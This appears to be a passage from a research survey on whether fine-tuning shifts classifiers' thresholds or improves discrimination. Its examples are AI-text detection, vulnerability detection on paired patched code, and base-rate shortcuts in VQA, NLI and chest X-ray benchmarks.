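To test the influence of labels, he then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgements of whether a German news text came from a person or an AI. The labels were correct in one version and random in another. The table shows the resulting d', averaged over three training runs.

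| Test texts | Conversations only | With random labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on random labels is a useful control because it teaches a model the question and the answer words, but not which texts should get which answer. The gap between the last two columns is the effect of the information in the labels. On the newspaper articles, the gap was 2.23, which corresponds to an increase in AUROC from about 0.48 to 0.94. Moving the threshold can't produce that increase.

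Probes trained on the fine-tuned model distinguished human from AI texts about as well as probes trained on the base model. So fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to use information it already represented, much like the models that learned to report their confidence.

But on chat messages, training with correct labels made the model worse than chance. The features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. Laubrock checked this with a probe trained on news in the base model. The probe's scores for individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels and 0.04 with those of the model trained on random labels. The gains from fine-tuning looked general because discrimination improved on three kinds of text, but the model had learned cues rather than a general ability to recognise AI writing.

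This experiment doesn't explain why ordinary post-training made the models worse at judging authorship. Fine-tuning on the conversations alone left OLMo 2 close to its base version. But the developers' own fine-tuning, which used about 940,000 conversations and updated all of the weights, lowered d' to about −0.5 on both the newspaper articles and the textbook summaries.

Post-training also made most models switch from underreacting to a stated base rate to overreacting, by an amount that depended on word order. When the stated share of AI texts rose from 20% to 80%, the ideal shift in log-odds was 2.77. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 if the prompt named the share of AI texts first, and by 5.61 if it named the share of human texts first.

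Because post-trained models produce more extreme log-odds, Laubrock also measured the shift relative to the spread of log-odds among texts of the same class. Base models shifted by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. Post-training therefore increased the shift much less than the raw figures suggest, and in one model family it reduced the shift.

In the base models, the stated base rate shifted every text's score by nearly the same amount, as a change of threshold would. After post-training, the shift varied considerably from text to text. Stating a base rate could therefore change how the models rank the texts as well as the threshold, although Laubrock found no consistent effect on d'.

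### Survey answers and transfer between tasks

On some tasks, the desired output is a set of frequencies. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, asked models to predict how people with a given background would answer a survey question. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a small sample of real responses and compared the predictions with the full survey.

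One baseline needs no language model and predicts the frequencies in the training sample. The table gives the average error on five surveys, measured by how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn the prediction into the true distribution.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.808 | 0.942 | 0.951 |
| Frequencies in the training sample | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
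| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Distribution shift alignment | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Ordinary fine-tuning does much better than the untuned models, but the model's knowledge of people added little to that improvement. Copying the training frequencies gives about 98% of the same improvement for Qwen3-4B, and for Llama it does slightly better than fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues improved on this by adding a second stage of training. It teaches the model how answers shift when one feature of a person's background changes, such as living in a city rather than a village, and pools this information across many groups. They estimate that it cuts the number of real responses needed for a given accuracy by 53% to 69%.

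Ordinary fine-tuning was more useful for survey questions and populations absent from the training data, where the model had no frequencies to copy. It reduced Qwen3-4B's average error across three such tests from 0.106 to 0.075. The model had learned something that transferred to new data, although a general correction of its biases could account for some of the gain.

A label balance learned on one dataset can also affect results on another. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, about 20% of which were negative. They also fine-tuned it on a version of the dataset in which half the reviews were negative, then tested both fine-tuned models on other tasks.

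| Test | Untuned | 20% negative in training | 50% negative in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 51.5% | 77.2% | 57.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 31.8% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| Toxic text | 38.5% | 39.1% | 50.1% |

Balancing the training data lowered accuracy on film reviews by 19 points and raised it on toxic text by 11. Both models leaned towards "negative" on the film reviews, and the one trained on balanced data leaned further, which is consistent with a threshold shift.

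The size of the drop is harder to explain. Raising the share of negatives from 20% to 50% should add about ln 4 to the log-odds of "negative". On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, such as IMDB, the equal-variance model predicts that this would reduce accuracy from 77% to about 69% if the threshold started at its optimum. The drop would be larger for a model that already leaned towards "negative", as this one did. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the model may also have learned to treat long reviews as negative, because negative reviews on Flipkart are longer than positive ones. They measured accuracy but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether the threshold moved, discrimination changed, or both.

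### Conditions for better discrimination

Labels seem to improve discrimination only if they contain information that the model's current answers lack. In *Why2Speak*, discrimination appears to have improved when the training data corrected the model's mistakes, but not when the data contained only its successes. Dong and colleagues' results show a similar contrast between training on correct labels and training to copy a model with a shifted threshold.

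The gain in discrimination from fine-tuning also depends on how much room the model has to improve. On Laubrock's set of affirmative statements about various facts, the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d' of 1.79, compared with 2.15 for the probe, and post-training raised the answers only to 1.84. On negated statements, the gap between answers and probe was far larger, and so was the improvement. The supplementary runs in FOCUS also fit this pattern, since Gemma started with a lower AUROC than MedGemma and gained more.

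The strength of the training also matters. In the same runs, Restrepo and colleagues varied a LoRA setting called alpha, which scales the effect of the added weights. Gemma's AUROC on held-out photographs from the training dataset rose by 0.052 with alpha at 8, 0.089 at 16 and 0.096 at 32. This fits Zhang and Wu's finding that broad preferences change faster than knowledge. A short or weak round of fine-tuning may be enough to move the threshold, while better discrimination takes longer.

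These conditions are tentative because they come from comparing studies that differ in their models, tasks and amounts of training. Laubrock's experiment with random and correct labels is the best controlled, because it used the same conversations and training procedure for both.

Better discrimination carries over to a new dataset only if the same cues work there. After Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on other datasets, its stated confidence better distinguished correct from incorrect answers to medical questions (AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75), legal questions (0.58 to 0.63) and questions about common misconceptions (0.67 to 0.73). These gains were smaller than on the training datasets. On the misconceptions questions, AUROC improved but calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18, because the overall level of confidence the model had learned in training did not fit them.

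## What do models fine-tuned to find software vulnerabilities learn?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, such as a missing check that lets outside data overwrite memory. Vulnerability benchmarks usually show a model one function, a self-contained block of code, and ask whether it is vulnerable. Zibaeirad and Vieira studied this task and concluded that fine-tuning only shifts the threshold. The task is good for checking that claim because vulnerable code is rare, so a model can gain a lot of accuracy by answering "safe" more often. Also, when programmers repair a vulnerable function, they create a nearly identical safe one to compare it with.

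### High accuracy on rare flaws

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of 235,768 functions, 3.0% of them vulnerable. In its test set, 2.7% are vulnerable, so a model that calls every function safe would be 97.3% accurate. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five code models on PrimeVul, and all five were slightly less accurate than that, at 96.7% to 97.0%.

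The models had still learned to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones to some extent. Ding and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it raised false alarms on at most 0.5% of the safe functions, then measured how many vulnerable functions it caught. Random scores would catch about 0.5% of them. The models fine-tuned on PrimeVul caught between 8.5% and 11.2%, while copies trained on an older dataset, BigVul, caught 3.2% to 4.9%. Adding a constant to every score can't change this measure, so the PrimeVul models did discriminate better than the BigVul copies on this test. Better labels may be part of the reason. In manual checks, about nine in ten of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct, compared with one in four of BigVul's.

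### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Fixing a vulnerability often changes very little in the code. In one fix to the Linux kernel, a programmer replaced a true/false flag with a counter because the flag couldn't keep track of several users of the same memory. The code's purpose and style stayed the same, so a model could not use them to tell the vulnerable version from the fixed one.

Ding and colleagues built a strict test from such repairs. They matched vulnerable functions with their patched versions, kept the pairs that shared at least 80% of their text, and sorted a model's answers into four outcomes:

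| Outcome | Answer on the vulnerable version | Answer on the patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (P-C) | "vulnerable" | "safe" |
| Both vulnerable (P-V) | "vulnerable" | "vulnerable" |
| Both benign (P-B) | "safe" | "safe" |
| Reversed (P-R) | "safe" | "vulnerable" |

Any constant answer scores 50% accuracy on such a test and gets no pair right. A model that answers "vulnerable" at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses equally many. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) therefore subtracts the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones and calls the result the net score. The net score equals the recall on vulnerable code minus the false alarm rate on patched code, which is the index Peirce calculated for Finley.

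The five models that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned on PrimeVul got 1.1% to 3.0% of the pairs right, and their net scores were between −0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. The smallest model, CodeT5, for example, flagged about 15% of the vulnerable functions and 1% of the safe ones in the full test set, judging by its accuracy and F1. On the pairs, it flagged 14.0% of the vulnerable functions and 14.2% of their patched versions. CodeT5 had learned to recognise the kind of function in which vulnerabilities occur, but not to tell whether the vulnerability was still there.

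Ding and colleagues also tried to counter the imbalance by multiplying UniXcoder's training penalty for errors on vulnerable functions by up to 40. The model then flagged both versions in 18% to 26% of pairs, up from 12%. It still missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions at the fixed false alarm rate, so the larger penalty mostly lowered its threshold for flagging a function.

Newer and larger models often fail in the same way. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs, and 37 had net scores statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. Among the seven commercial and large open models, Grok-4.3 had the best net score, at 22 points. Of the 68 models, 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than independent guesses would match, which suggests that the answers depended mainly on the code the two versions share.

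### One model, two opposite biases

Zibaeirad and Vieira built their benchmark, CWE-Trace, from 417 pairs of vulnerable and patched code in the Linux kernel. The historical set contains 314 pairs from 2024 or earlier. The other 103 pairs date from 2025, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Zibaeirad and Vieira posed each case both as an open question and with a hint naming the type of weakness to look for. Models could abstain, but abstentions counted as errors.

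None of the 23 models tested exceeded 52.1% accuracy, averaged over the two sets. Eight were untuned, and the other 15 were made by using LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, Llama3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-32B separately on each of five vulnerability datasets.

To show how the models failed, Zibaeirad and Vieira introduced the Directional Failure Index, recall on vulnerable code minus recall on safe code. It is +100 for a model that calls everything vulnerable and −100 for one that calls everything safe. On a balanced test without abstentions, the index depends only on how often the model answers "vulnerable", so it has to be read alongside accuracy. The table shows both for Llama3.1-8B on the historical set, averaged over the two forms of the question.

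| Llama3.1-8B | Recall, vulnerable | Recall, safe | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.0% | 70.4% | 49.7% | −41 |
| Tuned on PrimeVul | 1.8% | 94.1% | 47.9% | −92 |
| Tuned on VDISC | 92.7% | 6.4% | 49.5% | +86 |

Llama's accuracy hardly changed with fine-tuning, but it called nearly everything safe after training on PrimeVul and nearly everything vulnerable after training on VDISC, a collection of 1.29 million functions.

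Half of the samples in CWE-Trace are vulnerable, and both changes moved the answers further from an even split, so neither is base-rate matching on that benchmark. On a test with 2.7% vulnerable code, if the recalls stayed the same, accuracy would be 69% for the untuned model, 92% after PrimeVul and 9% after VDISC. Training on PrimeVul would then look like a great success, although the tuned model finds fewer than 2% of the vulnerabilities.

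### Qwen's gain from answering

Qwen3-4B seemed to benefit most from fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the historical set rose from 14.3% to between 41.7% and 49.7%, depending on the training data. But the untuned model abstained on 63% of the samples, while the tuned variants abstained on 4% to 20%.

Qwen's accuracy on the samples it answered was 39% before fine-tuning and 50% to 52% afterwards. The variant tuned on the LineVul dataset gained 35 points overall. If it had answered as often but kept the old accuracy of 39%, it would still have gained 23 points. The other 12 points came from its accuracy rising to about that of a coin toss.

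### Does the base model's bias dominate?

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that a model's initial bias towards "safe" or "vulnerable" dominates the effect of fine-tuning. The biases were stable across the two sets of code. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, had an index of −86 on the historical set and −89 on the 2025 set.

They were much less stable under training. Llama's index differed by 179 points between the variants fine-tuned on PrimeVul and VDISC, about the same as the gap between the two most extreme of the eight untuned models. The choice of training data can therefore matter as much as the choice of base model.

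The wording of the question could also reverse a bias. Without a hint, the untuned Mistral model recognised 88% of the vulnerable samples and 11% of the safe ones in the historical set. With a hint, it recognised 20% and 74%. The indices for these results are +78 and −54, but the published index is their average, +12, which makes the model look nearly unbiased.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 don't support the conclusion either. Zibaeirad and Vieira write that fine-tuning often amplified this model's tendency to call code vulnerable, but all five tuned variants leaned towards calling it safe, with indices from −31 to −99 on the historical set. The untuned DeepSeek-R1 in the comparison also appears to have 7 billion parameters, while the tuned one has 32 billion, so the difference between them could come from the model rather than the training.

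On the historical set, 14 of the 15 tuned variants leaned towards "safe". That would fit the original training data, since in four of the five datasets less than 7% of the examples are vulnerable. But Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated the vulnerable examples in PrimeVul, MegaVul and VDISC 15 to 20 times, which raised the base rate a model could learn. By their figures, vulnerable examples then made up about 42% to 49% of the PrimeVul data and about 51% to 58% of the VDISC data.

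Those shares could explain Llama's reversal. A model that can't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code and always gives the more common answer would predict "safe" after PrimeVul and "vulnerable" after VDISC. However, Qwen and DeepSeek tended to predict "safe" after VDISC, and also after Devign, which oversampling had made about 63% vulnerable. The label balance therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and the experiment did not vary the oversampling separately from the dataset.

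### Is there hidden discrimination?

Zibaeirad and Vieira base their claim that only the threshold moved on the models' final answers, and they report no AUROC or other threshold-free measure of detection. This is a weakness because a model's scores can separate the classes well even when its answers are nearly constant, as Villuri and colleagues found with the small Qwen model.

The accuracy figures make a large hidden improvement unlikely. Under the equal-variance model, a detector with a d' of 1 that called 93% of the samples vulnerable would score about 55%. After fine-tuning on VDISC, Llama answered "vulnerable" about that often but scored 49.5%. A small improvement could still have gone unnoticed.

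Cichoń and Dmitruk used a threshold-free measure, though not on Zibaeirad and Vieira's tuned variants. They checked how often a model preferred "yes" over "no" more strongly for the vulnerable version of the code than for the patched version. In six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, this was true of 45% to 55% of pairs, which is about chance, so a better threshold would not have helped these models much.

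Linear probes trained on the models' activations did better. On pairs of nearly equal length, they ranked the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time in the median model. But when the patch made the function shorter, the median was only 55%. The probes seem to have relied largely on signs of added code rather than on the flaw itself.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested seven models that other developers had tuned for security work. The models' net scores ranged from −3 to +4 points, or about 48% to 52% accuracy on the pairs. This fits the view that such tuning often adds little ability to recognise a repair.

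### Naming the type of weakness

Zibaeirad and Vieira also asked models to name the type of weakness in vulnerable code. They conclude that detection and understanding are separate abilities, partly because fine-tuning improved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at naming the broad family of a weakness by 9 to 26 points without improving detection.

Here too, a model can score well by using the base rate. In the 2025 set, 60.2% of the vulnerabilities belong to one family, improper control of a resource over its lifetime. The best untuned model named the right family in 61.0% of cases, barely more than the 60.2% it would have scored by always naming that family. When every family counted equally, the highest score was 23.8%, while always giving the same answer would score 20% because five families were present. DeepSeek's gains are in the measure that gives common families more weight, so they could come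 from learning which family is most common.

### Training against patches or unrelated code

A model trained to separate vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones can succeed by learning what vulnerable functions tend to look like. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, call this the Semantic Trap. To study it, they fine-tuned five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with the same vulnerable functions. The safe examples were patched versions of those functions in one dataset and unrelated functions in the other.

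Huang and colleagues trained some copies to answer directly and others to reason first. The second group learned from explanations written by a stronger model that knew the correct labels. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Recall, vulnerable | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
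|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Unrelated | Unrelated | 85.0% | 23.7% | 80.7% |
| Direct answer | Unrelated | Patched | 97.0% | 94.4% | 51.3% |
| Direct answer | Patched | Patched | 77.7% | 67.6% | 55.0% |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | Unrelated | 67.2% | 30.2% | 68.5% |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | Patched | 69.4% | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| With reasoning | Patched | Patched | 59.8% | 54.0% | 52.9% |

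Base-rate matching can't explain the balanced accuracy of 80.7% in the first row. Llama had learned features that distinguish vulnerable functions from unrelated ones. In the second row, it flagged 94% of the patched functions, which have nearly all the same features as the vulnerable ones. This suggests that the features it learned were surface cues.

Huang and colleagues mainly use F1, which does not show this collapse. On the patched test, all five direct-answer models trained on unrelated code had an F1 between 72.4% and 72.9%. The published rates imply that about 57% of the test functions were vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score about 73%. The Llama model trained on patches had a lower F1, 68.0%, even though it was slightly better at telling vulnerable code from patched code.

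The false alarm rate of 94% may be partly due to memorisation. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, so recall should be similar on the two tests, but Llama's rose from 85% to 97%. This may be because the researchers split each dataset separately. Many vulnerable functions in the patched test would then have been in the other dataset's training data, and the model could have recognised both them and their patches. This problem wouldn't affect models trained and tested on the same dataset. When the training and test data both used patches, the five direct-answer models had balanced accuracies between 52.6% and 55.7%.

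### The effect of reasoning

Huang and colleagues found that reasoning supervision greatly reduced false alarms on patched code. For the Llama model trained on unrelated code, the false alarm rate fell by 30 points, but recall fell by 28, so balanced accuracy rose by only about one point. Raising the threshold for flagging code as vulnerable would have had much the same effect. On unrelated code, the reasoning version was considerably worse than the direct one at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

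Reasoning did make the models less sensitive to superficial changes. Huang and colleagues renamed parameters, inserted comments and added code that never runs, none of which affects whether a function is vulnerable. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the direct-answer models, but mostly by no more than 1.1 points for the reasoning models. The direct-answer models evidently relied partly on names and layout.

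Qwen3-8B allows a comparison with the untuned model, because it could already reason before fine-tuning. After training with reasoning on each dataset, it gave these results on the matching test:

| Safe code | Stage | Recall, vulnerable | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | Untuned | 28.2% | 24.8% | 51.7% | 38.4% |
| Patched | Fine-tuned | 49.3% | 43.0% | 53.2% | 54.3% |
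| Unrelated | Untuned | 27.2% | 20.0% | 53.6% | 37.9% |
| Unrelated | Fine-tuned | 61.2% | 26.7% | 67.2% | 67.4% |

On patched code, most of the 16-point gain in F1 came from answering "vulnerable" more often. On unrelated code, the same method also taught the model cues that helped it tell vulnerable code from safe code.

The direct-answer models made some use of the patches when they were large enough. In a separate experiment with complete pairs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.8% on the most similar pairs to 64.1% on pairs with larger changes. A human would also notice large changes more easily, so this result alone doesn't show that the model relied on a shortcut.

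### Missing context and unreliable labels

Sometimes a function alone doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it's vulnerable. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) describes a patched function that seems to use memory without checking whether the program obtained it. It calls a second function that stops the program if the memory isn't available. A model given only the first function could reasonably classify it as vulnerable.

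Li and colleagues argue that such gaps have made models look worse than they are. They tested 13 models, none fine-tuned for this task, on 400 pairs. Given only the functions, most models were 50% to 55% accurate. Li and colleagues then supplied related functions, type definitions and global variables, and changed the scoring. DeepSeek-R1 (the full 671-billion-parameter model) reached 67% accuracy and got 37% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for coin tosses. A model that couldn't tell vulnerable functions from safe ones would fall well short of 37%, however often it answered "vulnerable".

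However, the new test also helped the models in other ways. The prompts described the type of weakness to look for and marked potentially relevant lines. If a model flagged patched code for a reason unrelated to the original flaw, Li and colleagues told it to disregard that reason and try again. They were stricter about vulnerable code, crediting a model for flagging it only if the model's explanation identified the real flaw. The higher scores therefore reflect the scoring as well as the context.

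The smaller models in Zibaeirad and Vieira's study scored near or below 50% accuracy on CWE-Trace, even though it includes relevant type definitions and, where necessary, several interacting functions. Li and colleagues found that larger models made better use of context, which may explain some of the difference in results.

Poor labels may also explain why fine-tuning taught these models so little. Ding and colleagues examined 50 "vulnerable" functions from Devign, one of the datasets that Zibaeirad and Vieira used, and judged only 24% of the labels correct. Zibaeirad and Vieira also found contradictory labels in their training data. When tested on balanced data from the training distribution, the models performed near chance even on the training examples. This suggests weak supervision rather than overfitting, and leaves open whether the same models could learn more from accurate labels.

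Reinforcement learning may do better. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO that got 21.1% of pairs right on the OpenVul benchmark, where a judge also checked the explanations. The untuned Qwen3-4B got 7.5%. But a model can also get more pairs right by changing how often it answers "vulnerable", so we would need the share of reversed pairs to know how much discrimination improved.

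## How do models exploit base rates that differ between groups of inputs?

A benchmark with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases overall can still have base rates that differ between groups of inputs. "Yes" may be correct for most questions with one wording and wrong for most questions with another, or most positive cases may come from one source and most negative cases from a second. A model can then score well by recognising which group an input belongs to and giving that group's usual answer. The detectors that separated vulnerable functions from unrelated ones by surface cues in the code may have worked partly in this way. Balanced accuracy and AUROC can reveal that a model favours the same answer on every input, but not that it relies on differences between groups.

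### Two groups with opposite base rates

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases in group A, of which 90% are positive, and 1,000 in group B, of which 10% are positive. Half of all the cases are positive, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%. A model that can only recognise the group can reach 90% accuracy by answering "yes" to every case in A and "no" to every case in B, which gets 900 cases right in each group. Its balanced accuracy is also 90%, because it labels 900 of the 1,000 positives and 900 of the 1,000 negatives correctly.

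A model that scores every case in A as 1 and every case in B as 0 has an AUROC of 0.90 when all cases are pooled. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting as half. The positive comes from A and the negative from B with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the positive then scores higher. The reverse happens with probability 0.01. In the remaining 0.18, both come from the same group and tie, which adds 0.09 to the 0.81. Within each group, every case has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

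Counting the model's answers would not reveal the problem either, because it says "yes" to exactly half of the cases.

The next table compares this model with two that have information about the individual cases, with a d' of 1 within each group. One ignores the groups. The other also uses each group's base rate, so the formula for the best threshold puts its threshold ln 9, or about 2.20, below the midpoint in A and the same distance above it in B.

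| What the model uses | Accuracy | Pooled AUROC | AUROC inside each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 90.0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Case only | 69.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Group and case | 90.1% | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The model that uses only the groups is 21 points more accurate than the model that uses only information about individual cases. Adding the case information to the group information raises accuracy by 0.1 points.

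A model can learn each group's base rate in the same way it learns the overall label balance. If an input feature equals 1 in group A and 0 in group B, its weight acts like an output bias for group A alone. Training keeps changing the weight until the average prediction in group A matches that group's base rate. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the pooled AUROC even if the model learns only the base rate of each group.

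### Answer priors in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a photograph. Early models often gave the usual answer for the type of question, such as "2" for "how many" and "white" for "what color is". The test questions had the same common answers as the training questions, so these answers were often correct.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, took the habit's reward away. They divided two existing datasets into new training and test sets, called VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), in which each question type has different common answers. For "what sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They trained and tested the same models on the old and new splits. These are the results for the first dataset:

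| Model | Original split | Changed priors |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each question type | 35.1% | 8.4% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 20.2% |
| Question and image, simple baseline | 54.4% | 23.5% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 55.9% | 26.9% |
| Neural Module Networks | 54.8% | 29.6% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 61.0% | 34.4% |

Adding the image to the question-only model raised its score by only six points on the original split. The second dataset was meant to weaken the priors by pairing every question with two similar images that have different answers, but a question-only model still scored 43.0% on it.

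Models that saw the image also relied on the priors. On yes/no questions, MCB's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 38.0%. A model that merely failed to understand the images would have scored about 50%, so the priors MCB had learned in training must have led it to wrong answers.

The new split is an extreme test, however. Agrawal and colleagues kept each combination of question type and answer on one side of the split, so the correct answer to a test question was almost never correct for that question type in training. The drop shows that the models learned the priors, but a milder change in the priors would have caused a smaller drop.

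### Judging a pair of sentences from one of them

Natural language inference (NLI) datasets contain pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must predict whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Paid workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs. They were given an image caption as the premise and asked to write one hypothesis of each kind, so the three labels are almost equally common.

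In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it could not properly judge whether a hypothesis followed, but it still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

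The workers' writing habits created groups with different base rates. To contradict a caption, they often used words like "nobody", "no" and "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer because the workers added plausible details. Most of these clues were infrequent, but together they covered much of the dataset.

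*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, a model that saw only the hypothesis was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On SPR, a dataset made from templates, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result from a model that saw both sentences was 80.6%. On the other four datasets, it gave every pair the most common label, which scored 85.3% on one of them, ADD-1. So the same method learned the overall base rate on some datasets and the base rates of groups on others, depending on what the hypotheses revealed about the labels.

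Replacing the human writers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that the models' writing has some patterns in common.

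### Pneumonia and the hospital

In medical imaging, the group can be the hospital where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. They trained image networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai, NIH or both, and kept those from Indiana as an outside test set. The table gives the AUROC on each test set.

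| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals raised the pooled AUROC to 0.931. But within each hospital, the joint model was no better than the model trained there alone, apart from a difference of 0.003 at Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.861 by ranking the pooled images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

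To test whether the difference in base rates caused the gain, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below, calculated as in the two-group example, shows what a model would score by recognising only the hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
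|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the higher the network scored on the pooled test, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana results were lower for the unbalanced sets than for the balanced one, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the intervals overlap. The extra AUROC was therefore clearly specific to the two hospitals, but the evidence that learning the shortcut made the network worse elsewhere is weaker.

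A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Differences in base rates can inflate a model's AUROC even within one hospital. Among portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards had pneumonia labels, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Checking for differences between hospitals would not have revealed this one, and Zech and colleagues understood it only after looking through the images by hand.

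### Current multimodal models

Language models can use the same kind of pattern in newer benchmarks. VSI-Bench tests whether a model understands the layout of a room from a video. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, a similar test with still images, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that mention them.

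Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions, generated from VSI-Bench's templates but about other rooms. They tested it both with the video and "blind", with only the question's text. They also created VSI-Bench-Debiased by removing 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, mainly those whose answers were easy to guess from answer statistics.

| Test | Stage | With video | Blind | Difference |
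|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| VSI-Bench | After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | Before fine-tuning | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | After fine-tuning | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Fine-tuning raised the score with video by 20.4 points and the blind score by 18.8, so most of the gain may not reflect better spatial understanding. The advantage from seeing the video grew by only 1.6 points on the full benchmark but by 5.7 on the reduced one, so fine-tuning may have taught the model some real skill as well as the answer patterns.

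A model can also answer questions without seeing the image or video by using knowledge from pretraining, such as how tall refrigerators usually are. To separate such knowledge from patterns in a benchmark, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of a test set's questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every question. On VSI-Bench, its score rose from 24.7 before this training to 42.7. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, its score stayed at about 34, even though GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. GPT-4o's success without images on MMMU therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge rather than the benchmark's answer patterns.

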